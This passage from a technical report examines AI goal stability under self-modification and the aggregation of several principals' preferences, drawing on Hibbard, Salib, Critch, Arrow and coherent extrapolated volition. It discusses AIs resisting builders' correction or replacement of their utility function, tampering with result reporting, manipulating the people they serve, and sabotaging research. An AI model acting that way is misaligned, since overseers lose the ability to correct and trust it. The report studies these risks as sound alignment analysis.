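1. Suppose that the agent's policy at some step still makes the best choices by the initial utility function.
2. One of its options is to install the initial policy for the next step, which would act as well as possible after any observation.
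3. Consider another policy that would act worse than this after some observation.
4. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so installing the worse policy lowers the expected total.
5. The agent therefore doesn't install it, and the next policy also makes the best choices.

Since the initial policy is the best, the argument applies to every later step. Hibbard's earlier result, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is for an agent that rewrites itself only when the rewrite is strictly better. The newer theorem has no such restriction, so it also covers an agent that replaces slow code with faster code that behaves the same way. It concerns only the histories that the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might act badly in a situation that never arises.

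Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, which is fair, since such an agent is defined as one that chooses the best future according to its current utility function. Like Bostrom's informal argument, the theorem shows that the agent has a motive to keep its goal, but does not prove that a given successor shares it.

### The utility function as a free choice

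The proof requires only that the utility function give scores between 0 and 1 that ignore self-modification. Suppose the score at each step is the fraction of people still alive, counted among the 100 people on the list for the list goal and among the present population for the everyone goal. Both scores meet the conditions, so the proof holds for both goals. The theorems about hedonistic and ignorant agents also hold for both, so a hedonistic AI would abandon the people it was built to serve just as readily whether they were a royal family or all of humanity.

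The utility function's scores depend on what the AI has done and observed, so the AI needs some way of finding out who is alive. A few phone calls might be enough for a listed group, but a goal that covers everyone would need death records from every country. This extra work is part of defining the utility function, which the theorem takes as given.

Discounting has the same effect as Fallenstein's restriction to goals in which late actions make little difference, so it excludes a goal that gives a future a score of 1 if nobody ever goes hungry and 0 otherwise. The builders could instead score each day separately, whether the goal covers one family's descendants or all of humanity.

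Because a realistic agent preserves its goals, it will resist its builders' attempts to correct a mistake in its initial utility function. A dictator who left a daughter off the list of people to protect might be unable to add her later. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess AI tampering with the program that reports the results of its games, since this leaves the utility function unchanged.

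### Agents that make small mistakes

No real AI chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study agents that choose almost perfectly. It calls an agent an ε-optimiser if its choices give an expected total at most ε below the best possible. An agent that meets this standard in every situation never falls more than ε behind if it cannot modify itself, but its performance can deteriorate exponentially if it can.

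The reason is discounting. Suppose the agent installs a successor that will behave badly from step t onwards, causing an expected loss of δ as measured at that step. At step 1 this loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's standard permits any loss up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. It cannot exceed the maximum total, so the bound on the expected loss at step t is the smaller of two numbers:

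ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the maximum total is 100. The possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.03 at step 101 and about 1.5 at step 501. By step 918, the bound allows the AI to lose everything. With γ = 0.9, it does so by step 67, because an agent that discounts the future more heavily has less reason to care what its successors do.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound, but don't claim that every imperfect agent would. By the agent's own discounted standard, its loss at step 1 never exceeds 0.01. The deterioration matters if the builders care as much about people alive at step 918 as about those alive at step 1, and used discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computing power. The model also leaves out human overseers who might correct the AI.

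The bound depends only on ε, γ and t, not on the content of the utility function, so it is the same for the list goal and the everyone goal. But an error of 0.01 is equivalent to one person on the list being absent for one step, or 80 million people being absent for one step when the AI serves eight billion. To keep the initial error to at most one person for one step, the builders of the universal AI need an ε about 80 million times smaller.

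Yet with γ = 0.99, so much extra precision delays the point of possible total loss only from step 918 to step 2,729. Because the bound grows exponentially, the difference between the two projects is smaller than it first appears.

How long the AI has to work matters more than whom it serves. If each step is a month, step 918 is more than 76 years away, and the goals in both running examples end in 2100. An AI serving all future generations would still be needed after 2100, and so would one serving a single family's descendants.

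Errors of knowledge are less dangerous in this model. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or too low a discount factor. In each case the possible loss stays constant, because the agent still makes the best choices given its nearly correct knowledge and rejects any rewrite that looks worse. If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With an error of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.2 out of 100. The same error in the agent's beliefs raises the bound to about 18 out of 100, but this loss doesn't grow either.

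The bound for a wrong utility function applies to the group's total. If the builders leave one person off the list of 100, the score is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, so the bound is 2 out of 100. Omitting one person from eight billion hardly affects the bound, but either AI might still let the omitted person die.

An AI with the list goal can score 1 on its own goal and almost 0 on the everyone goal if the 100 people are alive and everybody else is dead. The error can thus be almost as large as possible, so the bound gives no assurance to people outside the group, even if the AI preserves its own goal perfectly.

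### Values that provide for their own revision

People's values change, and an AI that serves them may need to update its utility function to match. Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to values that humanity had outgrown. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes an AI that averages the values of a set of people, D, and periodically relearns them. The designers can define D with an explicit list, so the same equations work for 100 people or for everyone.

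Hibbard defines the agent so that it revises its utility function at set times, whether or not the revisions score well by its current one. His theorem that an agent will not choose to change its utility function therefore doesn't apply to these revisions. But if the agent can rewrite any of its code, it can presumably delete the schedule. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

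One solution is to put the learning inside a fixed utility function. Hibbard discusses a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent has several candidate utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on its experience. Hibbard observes that the probability-weighted average of the candidates is a single utility function that never needs to change.

Suppose a family wants a house either by the sea or in the mountains, and its AI assigns a probability of 60 per cent to the sea and 40 per cent to the mountains. A house of the right kind scores 1 and the other kind 0. If the AI builds by the sea without asking, its expected score is 0.6. If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, its expected score is 1, so it has a reason to keep its ability to learn. But if its utility function simply favours the sea and its developers plan to replace that function, the AI has a reason to prevent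 the replacement.

The fixed function can create a different problem if it rewards the AI for satisfying whatever wishes people have in the future, because the AI might change people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard avoids this by having the AI judge future events by the values people hold now. But the AI then uses those values until the next revision, which it again has a reason to prevent.

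The difficulty is the same whether the AI serves a family or all of humanity. It may be easier to manipulate 100 people than eight billion, so an AI serving a small group could have more opportunity to manipulate them. That affects how the builders must state the goal, but once they have a fixed utility function that includes the right kind of learning, the theorem about realistic agents applies, whoever's wishes the function follows.

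Revision can also change whom the AI serves. Hibbard suggests that the current members of D decide by consensus who counts as human, so D can come to include new kinds of beings. The members of a favoured group could use a similar rule to admit outsiders. They could also come to care about outsiders without admitting them, and an AI that followed their wishes would then help people it had previously ignored. Humanity might equally come to care about fewer people. If a value set allows revision, a proof that the AI will keep it doesn't guarantee that the AI will keep serving the same people.

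### Pressure from other agents

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the world doesn't react to the agent's choice of utility function. That assumption fails if people or other AIs can find out what the function is. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities like a human's, might then change its goal. The orthogonality thesis is the view that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

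Their account builds on one of Omohundro's exceptions, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge so that its threats become credible. In an example of their own, an AI needs Alice's help and promises to reward her for it. Once she has helped, the AI will gain nothing by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise would greatly lower its utility, Alice will help, and the AI does better even by its old utility function.

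Miller and colleagues think an AI will change its own utility function in most cases only if it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI that is far more powerful than everyone else doesn't care how they treat it, so it can keep its original goal.

Leaving people out may give an AI more reason to rewrite its utility function. Suppose an AI serves only 100 people, and outsiders have a 40 per cent chance of shutting it down. If it survives, its group gets 100 units of benefit, so the expected benefit is 60. If it visibly changes its utility function to give outsiders a share, the chance of a shutdown falls to 5 per cent and the group's benefit falls to 90 units. The group's expected benefit is then 85.5, so the AI should make the change even by its original standard.

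These figures are invented, and Miller and colleagues offer no general result on the question. They tell a fictional story in which an AI that cares only about paperclips adds its programmers to its utility function, and later all of humanity, because it realises that anyone it leaves out will rightly fear it. The incentive is plausible when outsiders are strong enough to do harm and can see whom the AI serves. An AI that already serves everyone has no human outsiders to win over.

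However, a blackmailer can threaten an AI that values every human life by threatening anyone, whereas an AI for 100 people would ignore a threat to strangers. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might respond to blackmail by publicly giving itself a strong aversion to giving in. That would also change its values, and the people it serves may not welcome the change if the blackmailer carries out the threat. An AI for everyone can also face rival AIs, or people who would prefer to rule.

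Some conflicts can also be resolved without a change of values. Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI has more reason to cooperate with humanity, and less to fight, when it is less likely to win. If it can make an enforceable agreement to share its benefits, it need not change its utility function. A favoured group could also include a share for outsiders from the start, and Bostrom thought it would have ample resources to do so.

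A strict requirement of provable stability would forbid the AI in the invented example from making the concession, leaving its group 25.5 units worse off. Proving that a successor has kept the original values may be no harder for this AI than for one that serves everyone, but this AI may lose more by following the rule.

There is still good reason to be strict. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that values only paperclips and another that values only thumbtacks. To form an alliance, both adopt a utility function that weights the two equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because under their new function the extra thumbtacks they would make in peacetime are worth more than the lost paperclips. The first AI now wants a universe without paperclips, even though each of its two changes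 was an improvement by the standard it had at the time.

The same could happen to an AI serving one family that allied with an AI serving another, or to an AI serving humanity that made a bargain with an AI from elsewhere. When the AI first changes its utility function, it can protect itself by also adopting a rule to accept a later change only if its original utility function would favour it too.

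In the most competitive case that Miller and colleagues consider, many AIs have the same technology, those that are slightly weaker die, and the AIs cannot agree to limit the competition. Each AI then has to devote more and more of its utility function to whatever makes other agents treat it well. Almost nothing of its original goal remains, whether that goal was to protect 100 people or everyone.

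### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

All these models assume that the AI knows its utility function. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts this for AIs that get their goals through training. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that such an AI would face the same danger from a more capable successor that people face from a more capable AI, so it might decline to build one.

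His example is an AI whose training rewards it for making paperclips. It happens to make them by bending metal, and comes to value bending for its own sake. It could train a successor with the same reward system, but the successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting, which the original AI would regard as a failure. The original AI can copy the reward system exactly, but it can't copy its own goal, because that goal is spread across billions of numerical parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

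Researchers have observed a milder version of the problem. They trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were worthless. It had learned to value keys at least as much as opening chests.

Salib expects an AI to recognise the danger of self-improvement before it can make self-improvement safe. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous, far fewer can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody knows how to reliably give a powerful AI a particular goal. If AIs acquire these abilities in the same order, they will at some point be able to improve themselves but have good reason to wait. He predicts that progress would then level off for a time at roughly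 human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AIs. He concedes that people might continue anyway, and suggests that a few AIs might cooperate to prevent this, even by sabotaging research.

If Salib is right, neither an AI trained to serve 100 people nor one trained to serve everyone could read its own goals. He also thinks that trained goals will usually refer to the AI itself. An AI that values only metal that it bends itself, for example, would create a competitor by copying itself. Neither of the example goals in this report refers to the AI, because each is about whether people are alive, not who keeps them alive. But an AI trained to serve either group might learn to value being the one that helps.

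Salib's argument is much weaker for an AI with an explicit utility function, like a Gödel machine, because the AI can give its successor the same function. An AI might also make itself faster without retraining. Salib replies that building better hardware would be slow and visible to people, and that an AI running much faster might develop new priorities.

The best reply is probably that an agent maximising expected utility will accept some risk of losing its goal if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose an AI now achieves 20 per cent of what it values, and a successor would achieve all of it if it kept the goal and none of it otherwise. Building the successor is then worthwhile if it has a more than 20 per cent chance of keeping the goal. If the AI already achieves 95 per cent, the chance must be above 95 per cent.

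The number of people an AI serves may affect how much risk it has reason to accept when rewriting itself. An AI of modest ability might be able to give 100 people nearly as much as any successor could, so it would have little reason to risk building one. The same AI serving eight billion people would probably fall much further short of what a successor could provide, so it could have reason to accept a far more dangerous rewrite. But a small group can also want more than any present AI could provide, such as control of the galaxy, and its AI would then have just as strong a reason to take the risk.

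## One AI acting for several people

The stability theorems assume a settled goal, but an AI that serves a family or all of humanity has to consider many people's utility functions, which may conflict. If its builders can combine these into one function, the theorems apply to that function as to any other. Economists have studied how to combine utility functions since the 1950s, and their answers depend more on whether the people agree about the facts than on how many people there are.

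### People who share their beliefs

The most encouraging result comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He assumed that each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group as a whole does so too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. He added a Pareto condition, which requires the group to respect unanimity. In a weak form, it requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, apart from a constant:

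U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The Pareto condition makes the group's valuation of a lottery depend only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a fair coin between two lotteries gives each member the average of their two expected utilities, and gives the group the average of its two valuations. The rule that takes the members' expected utilities to the group's valuation therefore always turns averages into averages, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

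The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so somebody still has to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. The weak condition even allows zero or negative weights, though Harsanyi's stronger conditions make them all positive.

Once that is done, the stability problem is the same as before. If every member's function meets the conditions of the theorem about realistic agents, and the weights are positive and add up to 1, the weighted sum meets them too. For example, if an AI gives Alice and Bob equal weight, a future worth 0.9 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob scores 0.6. The AI has the same motive to preserve this function as it would have to preserve Alice's alone, and the proof is the same for a sum with eight billion terms. The Löbian obstacle also remains, because "the weighted sum will be at least 0.6" can be substituted for G.

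### Rankings without strengths

Harsanyi's weights apply to strengths of preference. If the builders know only the order in which each person ranks the options, they run into a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and it asks for five things:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking covers every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
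- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how the members rank those two options.
- No member is a dictator, someone whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this for two or more people, however many, and three or more options.

Majority voting, for example, can break the second condition. Suppose Alice ranks the options A, B, C, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carol ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because A would need a higher score than itself. An AI that judged its successors by majority vote would have a reason to replace a successor that pursues A with one that pursues C, then one that pursues B, then one that pursues A again.

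Three friends are enough to cause this problem. It cannot arise with one person, because that person's own ranking meets every condition except the ban on dictators, which is pointless when there is nobody else to ignore. Builders of an AI that serves several people can avoid the problem by dropping a condition. For example, they could award points for each place in a ranking. This breaks the fourth condition but gives every option a definite score, and an AI can try to preserve these scores as it would any other utility function.

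### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's assumption that everyone assigns the same probabilities is more restrictive than it may look. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler observe in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them.

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (working paper 1993, journal article 1995), Mongin let people differ in both probabilities and utilities. He required the group to have a single probability for each event and a single utility for each outcome, and to satisfy a Pareto condition. He found that these requirements usually lead to some form of dictatorship.

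For example, suppose Alice thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.2. An AI can give a meal to Alice, Bob, both or neither. Each cares only about their own meal, which is worth 1 to them. The group assigns probability q to rain, weight w to Alice and weight 1 − w to Bob.

1. Alice is indifferent between a meal if it rains and an 80 per cent chance of a meal in a lottery whose odds everyone accepts. Bob gets nothing in either case, so he is indifferent too.
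2. By the Pareto condition the group must also be indifferent, so q × w = 0.8 × w.
3. The same reasoning about a meal for Bob gives q × (1 − w) = 0.2 × (1 − w).
4. If both weights are above zero, q has to be both 0.8 and 0.2, which is impossible.
5. So one of the weights is zero, and the group ignores either Alice or Bob.

The conclusion would be the same if Bob's probability were 0.79. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a much wider class of preferences, where it still arises if one person's most plausible belief differs slightly from the others'.

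Letting people hold a range of probabilities instead of exact ones does not help either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies this case by combining the usual Pareto condition with a second condition, that the group may rank option A at least as high as option B only if some member does. The group can then respect everyone's preferences only if all members share one exact prior. If they share the same range instead, one member must be a dictator in both tastes and beliefs.

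Mongin's theorem has an exception that might favour large groups. The theorem applies when people's probabilities or utilities are "affinely independent", which means that nobody's can be written as a mixture of the others'. Two people's probabilities are independent whenever they differ. But if everyone's opinion is a mixture of the same two weather models, a third person's probabilities can always be written as a mixture of the first two people's, provided those two differ. Mongin found that a compromise without a dictator is sometimes possible in such cases.

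It is also easier for one AI to act for people who want similar things. If Alice and Bob want exactly the same outcomes, the group can average their probabilities, because an option that is better on both sets of probabilities is also better on the average. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that tastes need only be sufficiently close, if the builders accept a slightly relaxed Pareto condition. A favoured group could therefore make the problem easier by choosing members with similar tastes, which a project for everyone cannot do. A favoured group whose members have conflicting tastes, such as a royal family whose members want each other's titles, would not have this advantage.

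### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Gilboa and colleagues replied that the Pareto condition is at fault. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who puts his chance of winning at p expects a utility of p − 5(1 − p) from the duel, which is above zero only if p is more than about 83 per cent. Both men want to fight because each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win. They cannot both be right, and their average utility will be −2 whoever wins, so it is hard to see why the group should endorse the duel merely because they both want it.

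The reply therefore restricts the Pareto condition to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. The restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. It still allows a dictator, who would have all the weight, but no longer requires one. Alice and Bob could have equal weights for both tastes and beliefs, and the group would then put the chance of rain at 0.5. An AI built this way has one utility function and one prior, so the theorem about realistic agents applies directly.

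*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can bind the group to a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. Suppose a key is in one of three drawers. Alice has looked in the left drawer and Bob in the right one, and both were empty. Each now gives the middle drawer a probability of 50 per cent. If a bet on the middle drawer wins 5 when the key is there and loses 6 when it isn't, both will decline it, so the group must decline it too, even though Alice and Bob together have enough information to know that the key is there. The paper adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition also knows enough to pool their information.

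Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different restriction in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but are suspicious of trade based on incompatible beliefs. They count an option as better for the group only if everyone prefers it and some shared belief would justify all these preferences. The duel fails this test because no single estimate gives both men more than an 83 per cent chance of winning.

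### Weights that follow the evidence

Economists who restrict the Pareto condition can keep the weights fixed. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) keeps the full condition and lets the weights change. He imagines two principals, such as two nations or a couple buying a domestic robot, who choose a machine's policy before they switch it on. Each principal judges the policy by their own prior and utility function. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other.

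Suppose the machine has one prize to award tomorrow, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and Alice and Bob again give rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The machine could toss a fair coin, which gives each of them an expected value of 0.5, or it could award the prize to Alice if it rains and to Bob if it doesn't. Alice and Bob each expect to win with probability 0.8 under the second policy, so both prefer it to the coin.

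Critch showed that every Pareto-optimal policy has a form that produces bets like this one. At each step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the principals' starting weights. P₁ is the probability, under the first principal's prior, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its own actions. E₁ is the utility this principal would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second principal.

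If Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5, rain changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. The machine therefore gives Alice the prize, and it uses the new ratio for its next decision. If they both think each day's weather is independent of the last, a second rainy day makes the ratio 16 to 1, whereas a dry second day returns it to 1 to 1.

The proof uses only basic geometry and probability:

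1. The machine can choose at random between policies, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a shape with no dents.
2. Every point on the outer edge of such a shape maximises w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility) for some pair of weights.
3. Each expected utility is a sum over the things the machine might observe, and each possible series of observations contributes its probability times the utility expected after it.
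4. The machine can choose separately for each series, so it does best by maximising the contribution of the one that occurs.

If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so they don't affect the choice. The weights then stay fixed, which gives Harsanyi's formula again. The result also extends from two principals to any number.

In the rain example, a machine with fixed equal weights would be indifferent about who gets the prize, so it could follow the bet by luck. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a cake to show that fixed weights can fail outright. Half a cake is worth 20 to either principal and a whole one 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No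 fixed weight gives them both as much:

| Fixed weight on Alice | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | Gives each of them half | 20 | 20 |
| Above ⅔ | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly one third, the robot may either split the cake or give it all to Bob, so Alice still expects at most 20. At exactly two thirds, Bob likewise expects at most 20.

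Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the bet produces 30 units of utility in total and sharing produces 40. By betting, the principals are certain to lose 10 units between them, and they accept the bet only because each is confident of winning. By the test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, the bet seems no better than the duel, since no shared belief about the colour would make both principals prefer the bet to sharing.

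Critch's defence is practical. He worries that nations will race to build separate AIs unless a jointly owned one looks attractive enough to each of them in advance, and one that settles their bets looks better to each. This is a good reason when the principals can walk away. It is weaker when the AI serves people who took no part in the negotiation, which presumably includes most of humanity, because they have no deal to reject.

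### What the successor has to keep

Critch's model separates the machine's inner workings from the world around it, so it leaves out machines that copy or rewrite themselves. He lists accounting for such machines as the hardest of six problems for later work. But we can combine his formula with the theorem about realistic agents.

The key is another result of his, that a Pareto-optimal machine behaves like an agent that has one utility function but is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice's beliefs are true and only her utility counts. In the other, the same is true for Bob. With equal starting weights, the agent gives each world a probability of 0.5. Rain raises the probability of Alice's world to 0.8 and lowers that of Bob's to 0.2, the same 4 to 1 ratio as before.

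We can therefore score a future at 0.8 if it rains and Alice gets the prize, and at 0.2 if it rains and Bob gets it. If it stays dry, the scores are reversed. The agent's own probability of rain is 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.8 and the coin toss 0.5. This doesn't contradict Mongin's theorem, which applies only when an outcome has the same value whatever the weather.

These scores lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the machine does and observes, so the theorem about realistic agents covers them. An ideal agent of that kind would keep this function too. However, the function depends not only on what the two principals want (their utility functions) but also on their priors, the starting weights and the rule for updating those weights.

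Losing any of these can leave the principals worse off. Suppose the cake robot replaces itself before it sees the cake. If its successor keeps both utility functions and the equal weights but drops the updating rule, it will split the cake, and Alice and Bob will each expect 20 instead of 27. The same happens if the successor keeps the rule but averages the two priors, because both principals then predict the colour equally well and the weights never change.

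An AI with one principal can replace a crude weather model with a better one and leave its utility function alone. This is harder for Critch's machine, where the crude models also determine how much weight each principal gets. Suppose it rains on Monday, and the AI discards Bob's model because it has done worse than Alice's. If Tuesday is dry, the weights should return to equality, but the AI can't calculate this without Bob's model, and he stays at a disadvantage of 4 to 1. A later version may also have sensors that neither principal imagined. Critch's model fixes the possible observations in advance, so somebody would have to decide what Alice's and Bob's priors imply about the new observations.

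An inspector could easily misread such a machine. Its weights may shift from 1:1 to 16:1 in two days without any change in its values, while a successor that kept its weights fixed would have broken the agreement. A proof of stability therefore has to cover the rule that updates the weights and everything that rule uses, rather than the current weights.

### When one principal starts to lose

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind that settled a bet between its two principals. It moved around a grid on their behalf, and they wanted it to reach different squares. The first believed that every move would work, and the second believed that each move had a 20 per cent chance of going astray.

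In a world where every move worked, the agent set off towards the second principal's square, but after eight moves it turned round and went to the first principal's. The second principal had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so that principal's relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value. In a world with unreliable moves, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to zero, and no later evidence could restore it.

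Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate what the second principal, who loses, would still expect to gain. This estimate held up until the agent turned round, then fell sharply. At that point a real principal might want to end the arrangement. Critch and Russell likewise say that such bets make negotiations more successful only if the principals are still willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled.

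Provable stability would help the winner, since the machine would have to reject a rewrite that gave the loser equal weight again. It would also make the loser's position permanent, so the loser might try to destroy the machine. A single principal can also regret an earlier instruction, but no second principal has an interest in holding them to it.

One conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to one that is Pareto-optimal but unfair, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely. Another was more hopeful and suggested that the method removes the problem of cheating, because principals gain by supplying a model that predicts well.

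That is not always true. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, Alice believes the cake is equally likely to be red or green, and Bob gives red a probability of 30 per cent. If both are honest, the robot splits the cake whichever colour it is. If Alice claims to be 61 per cent sure of red, a red cake raises her share of the weight just above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. A green cake lowers her share only to about 36 per cent, so she still gets half. By her real beliefs, she expects 25 if she makes the false claim and 20 if she is honest. Critch lists the incentive to misreport beliefs among the problems still to solve.

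### From one principal to two

Critch says that aligning an AI with a single person, or with a group in close agreement, is already a difficult problem, and he treats the case of several decision-makers as a further one. The formal results draw the line in much the same place:

| Whom the AI serves | What its successors must keep |
|---|---|
| One person | One utility function |
| Several people with the same prior | One weighted sum of utility functions |
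| Several people with different priors, under the 2004 rule | One weighted sum, with an averaged prior as the starting point for its beliefs |
| Several people with different priors, under Critch's rule | Every utility function, every prior, the starting weights and the updating rule |

The extra work begins when an AI serves two principals with different beliefs, such as a married couple with different views about the weather. Going from two people to eight billion adds more terms to Critch's formula without changing its form. An AI for a favoured group therefore avoids the extra work only if the group has one member or its members share their beliefs. Serving one principal and ignoring everyone else is a special case of the formula, with a weight of 1 for that principal and 0 for the rest.

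A principal in this sense has a single prior and a single utility function, which may not be true of a human being. Critch suggests that some people may behave roughly as if they combined several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and aims. As evidence favoured one outlook's beliefs, such a person would give more weight to its aims, which might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. An AI serving only that person could need the same machinery as an AI serving a couple.

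The number of people can still affect how the weights behave. Suppose everyone starts with equal weight, and each day one person gives a probability of 80 per cent to what actually happens while everyone else gives it 50 per cent. That person's weight relative to each of the others grows by a factor of 1.6 a day. It exceeds everyone else's combined weight after 10 days in a group of 100, and after 49 days in a population of eight billion. One person therefore takes longer to gain control in a larger population, but a larger population is also more likely to include someone with such a run of good predictions.

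Builders can avoid all this by letting the AI use its own beliefs to judge what is good for people. The list goal and the everyone goal both work this way, because each concerns only who should be alive in 2100, whatever those people expect to happen. But some principals will think the AI's beliefs are mistaken and expect less from it than from a machine that acts on theirs. Two business partners or two governments might therefore refuse to pay for such an AI.

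## Stating the values of one person, a chosen group or everyone

Harsanyi's weighted sum and Critch's updating rule both require utility functions as inputs, but nobody has managed to write one down for a real person. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would leave most of that work to the AI. The builders would supply information about people's minds and a procedure for working out what those people would want under better conditions. A favoured group could run the same procedure on fewer minds, but this would be much easier only if the number of minds is what makes the procedure hard.

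### From a mind to its wishes

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with an example of two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B, so Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to get box B.

In harder cases, the AI would start with a complete readout of Fred's brain, or a rougher model of his mind, and predict what he would want if he were different in certain ways:

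- He knows more, as with the diamond.
- He thinks faster, or has another week to consider his plans.
- He is more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and claims to be protecting others. The AI can see that he is acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified. It therefore doesn't count the killing among his wishes.
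- He has spent longer growing up in the company of other people.

Such predictions can fail, and Yudkowsky suggested some makeshift measures of how badly. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. He would agree at once with a wish at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

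An AI that served only Fred would need all of this. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to write the extrapolation as an ordinary computer program, and expected the builders to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that the builders may first need an AI that understands what they mean by their instructions, because even "know more" is a complicated idea. It advises against attempting CEV with the first powerful AI.

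### Looking for agreement

With more than one person, the AI also looks for coherence, which is strong agreement between people's extrapolated wishes without strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote because a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. The AI also needs more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. For example, it should stop a machine that turned people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would presumably object, but it should not choose people's pizza toppings, because they would disagree about them.

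Most of the procedure is the same for a small group and for everyone:

| Step | AI for 100 people | AI for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Record or model minds | 100 minds | Eight billion minds, or a sample |
| Extrapolate each person | The changes described for Fred | The same changes |
| Predict how people would influence each other | The 100 and everyone they deal with | Everyone |
| Look for agreement | Among the 100 | Among everyone, by the same rule |
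| Revise the procedure | If the 100 would want this | If humanity would want this |

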